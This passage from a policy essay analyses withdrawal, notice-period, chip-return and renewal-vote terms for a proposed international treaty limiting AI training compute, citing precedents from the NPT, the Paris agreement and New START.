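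Scher and colleagues want a longer halt because they think it may take decades to work out how to control a superintelligence, though they accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They would lift the limits only after safety researchers had spent years building a record of solving such problems. Finke's plan allows a longer halt if the new organisation proposes it and the members accept it. But the organisation has only five years to persuade them, and the limit could end if they disagree.

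### Testing the four-month notice period

Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre will take twelve. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, just over a quarter had notice periods of four months or less.

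The same four months give the members who stay much less time in practice, because a withdrawing state may already have a data centre and can prepare its data and code during the notice period. Suppose again that a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which 770,000 H100-equivalents could finish in a month. The table shows how long after giving notice the state would have its system if it broke no rule before leaving.

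| Withdrawing state | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Has 770,000 H100-equivalents | 5 months | 13 months |
| Has 100,000 | 12 months | 20 months |
| Has the chips but needs 12 months to build | 13 months | 13 months |

Four months' notice leaves five months to persuade or sanction a state that already has the data centre, and sanctions rarely work that fast. The twelve months in the MIRI draft are safer for the members who stay, but in Finke's emergency they would trap members, because the outsider could finish building and training in five months. No single state would need a fast exit if a majority could suspend the limit for everyone within weeks, once inspectors confirmed what the outsider was building. The notice period could then be twelve months, and members would be protected in both cases.

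Long notice also gives governments time to change their minds. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's terms delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined, and the country was out for only 107 days. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect (Helfer, 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). South Africa and the Gambia both revoked their notices to leave the International Criminal Court.

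An AI agreement should state that a government which revokes its notice of withdrawal must restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave. North Korea gave the three months' notice required by the NPT in March 1993, then suspended it in June with one day to go. In January 2003 it declared that it needed only that one remaining day, and many governments still don't accept its withdrawal.

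### Returning chips as the price of leaving

Under the MIRI draft, a withdrawing state must use its twelve months to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Members may still sabotage or attack its projects after it leaves if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find.

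Nuclear trade offers a milder precedent. Since 1978 American law has required new nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States demand its equipment and material back if the buyer tests a bomb or ends international inspections. An AI agreement could let members reclaim only the chips they had supplied under it, in return for a refund. A country that paid $24 billion for 770,000 H100s might get $14 billion back after two years, if the chips had lost two-fifths of their value. It would lose the means to train a dangerous system quickly, but keep its courts, its army and most of what it paid for the chips.

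Inspectors would have to count carefully, because a state that returned 90% of those chips would still have 77,000, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. The clause would also work only on buyers. Nobody could collect chips from the United States, whose companies design most of them, or the chips that China makes for itself.

Scher and colleagues list stronger options for those two. Each could let the other install switches that could permanently shut down its clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several states, as with flexHEG's shared keys. Or the two could put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. The first two methods carry the same danger of abuse as the shared keys. The third leaves the power with the host country, which is safer if the data centres are spread among several countries.

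### Ending unless renewed, or lasting until repealed

The MIRI draft may outlive its purpose because it has no end date, only a review conference every three years. Finke's agreement ends unless the members act to continue it, so it may lapse while the danger remains.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT also began with a limited term, 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995. A treaty with an end date can therefore become permanent, but only if its members choose to make it so.

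How they vote matters as much as the date. If renewal needs every member's consent, one state can end the agreement. If repeal needs every member's consent, one state can keep it going. Suppose ten members vote on renewal, and each independently misjudges whether the limit is still needed 20% of the time:

| Votes needed to renew | Ends although still needed | Continues although no longer needed |
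|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 89% | almost never |
| 7 of 10 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 10 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1 of 10 | almost never | 89% |

The last row is the same as an agreement that lasts until everyone votes to repeal it. Real governments copy one another, so the middle rows are too optimistic. Five votes seems a reasonable choice. Members can correct an unnecessary renewal at the next vote, as long as they still control the authority, but they may not be able to correct ending the agreement too early.

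The United States and China won't let eight smaller states decide for them, so renewal could require five votes, including at least one of theirs. Neither country could then end or extend the agreement with its vote alone, though either could still withdraw. But in the MIRI draft, a change needs the consent of both, so either can keep a limit on every other member indefinitely by refusing changes.

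Finke points out another problem with a fixed end date. Developers who expect the limit to lapse will prepare for that day, and lobbyists will concentrate on the vote. Raising the limit in steps would give both groups less to gain from the end date.

Members could also set different durations for different clauses. The training limit could last until a majority repeals it, because a single lapse might be irreversible. Powers over people, such as interviews and the monitoring of researchers' jobs, could expire every five years unless members renewed them, since members could restore them later if needed. A vote every five years could still come late. In the earlier invented example, the authority stopped being worth its danger between years 11 and 12, so members who renewed its powers in year 10 would not vote again until year 15.

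### The case for no exit at all

A single withdrawal could cause the disaster that the limit is meant to prevent, and other states might follow. A government could also threaten to leave in order to demand an exemption from inspections. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI. On that view, the limit should never be relaxed and no state has a good reason to leave.

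Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The UN Charter, for example, has no such clause. So if negotiators can't agree on exit terms and leave them out, they come close to banning exit. Article 62 allows a narrow exception if circumstances change fundamentally, and Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

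A legal ban doesn't stop a determined government from leaving, though. Indonesia left the UN in January 1965 and returned the next year. A state that can't leave lawfully may leave without notice, or stay and cheat. The other states then lose the months of warning and the inspectors who would have counted its chips.

A ban on leaving also discourages joining. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on earlier theory to argue that withdrawal clauses attract members by insuring them against changed conditions, while long notice periods protect them from others leaving suddenly. Suppose a government values joining an AI agreement at 10 but sees a 15% chance that the authority will become abusive. If it could not leave and would then lose 100, its expected loss is 15, so it stays out. If leaving would cut that loss to 40, its expected loss is 6, so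 it joins.

A state could also leave an abusive authority and still be bound by the limit. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's military command but remained a party to the alliance's treaty and its promise of mutual defence. Treaties can also bind a state after it has left. Helfer notes that some investment treaties protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after they end, and that a departing state still has to obey customary international law. *CIL and Withdrawal in the Age of Treaties* (Bradley and Gulati, 2010) defends the argument that states could sometimes be free to leave custom too, partly because this would encourage experiments. That is a good argument for most law, but a poor one for a rule against catastrophic risk, because the first failed experiment may leave no chance to try again.

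An AI agreement could therefore offer two ways to leave. A state that still accepted the training limit could leave the authority on three months' notice and keep its chips. It would no longer pay contributions or be bound by new decisions, but for ten years it would have to obey the limit in force when it gave notice and admit inspectors from other countries of its choice. A state that refused the limit would have to wait twelve months and return the chips it had bought. A government leaving an abusive authority could accept the first set of terms, but not if it wanted to build a superintelligence. Inspectors from a friendly country might overlook violations, so the remaining members should be able to reject some of the state's choices.

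These terms would be weakest against the United States and China, since nobody could force either to return its chips. If one gave notice, the other could do so the same day and leave at the same time, so the first to give notice would restart the race without gaining a head start.
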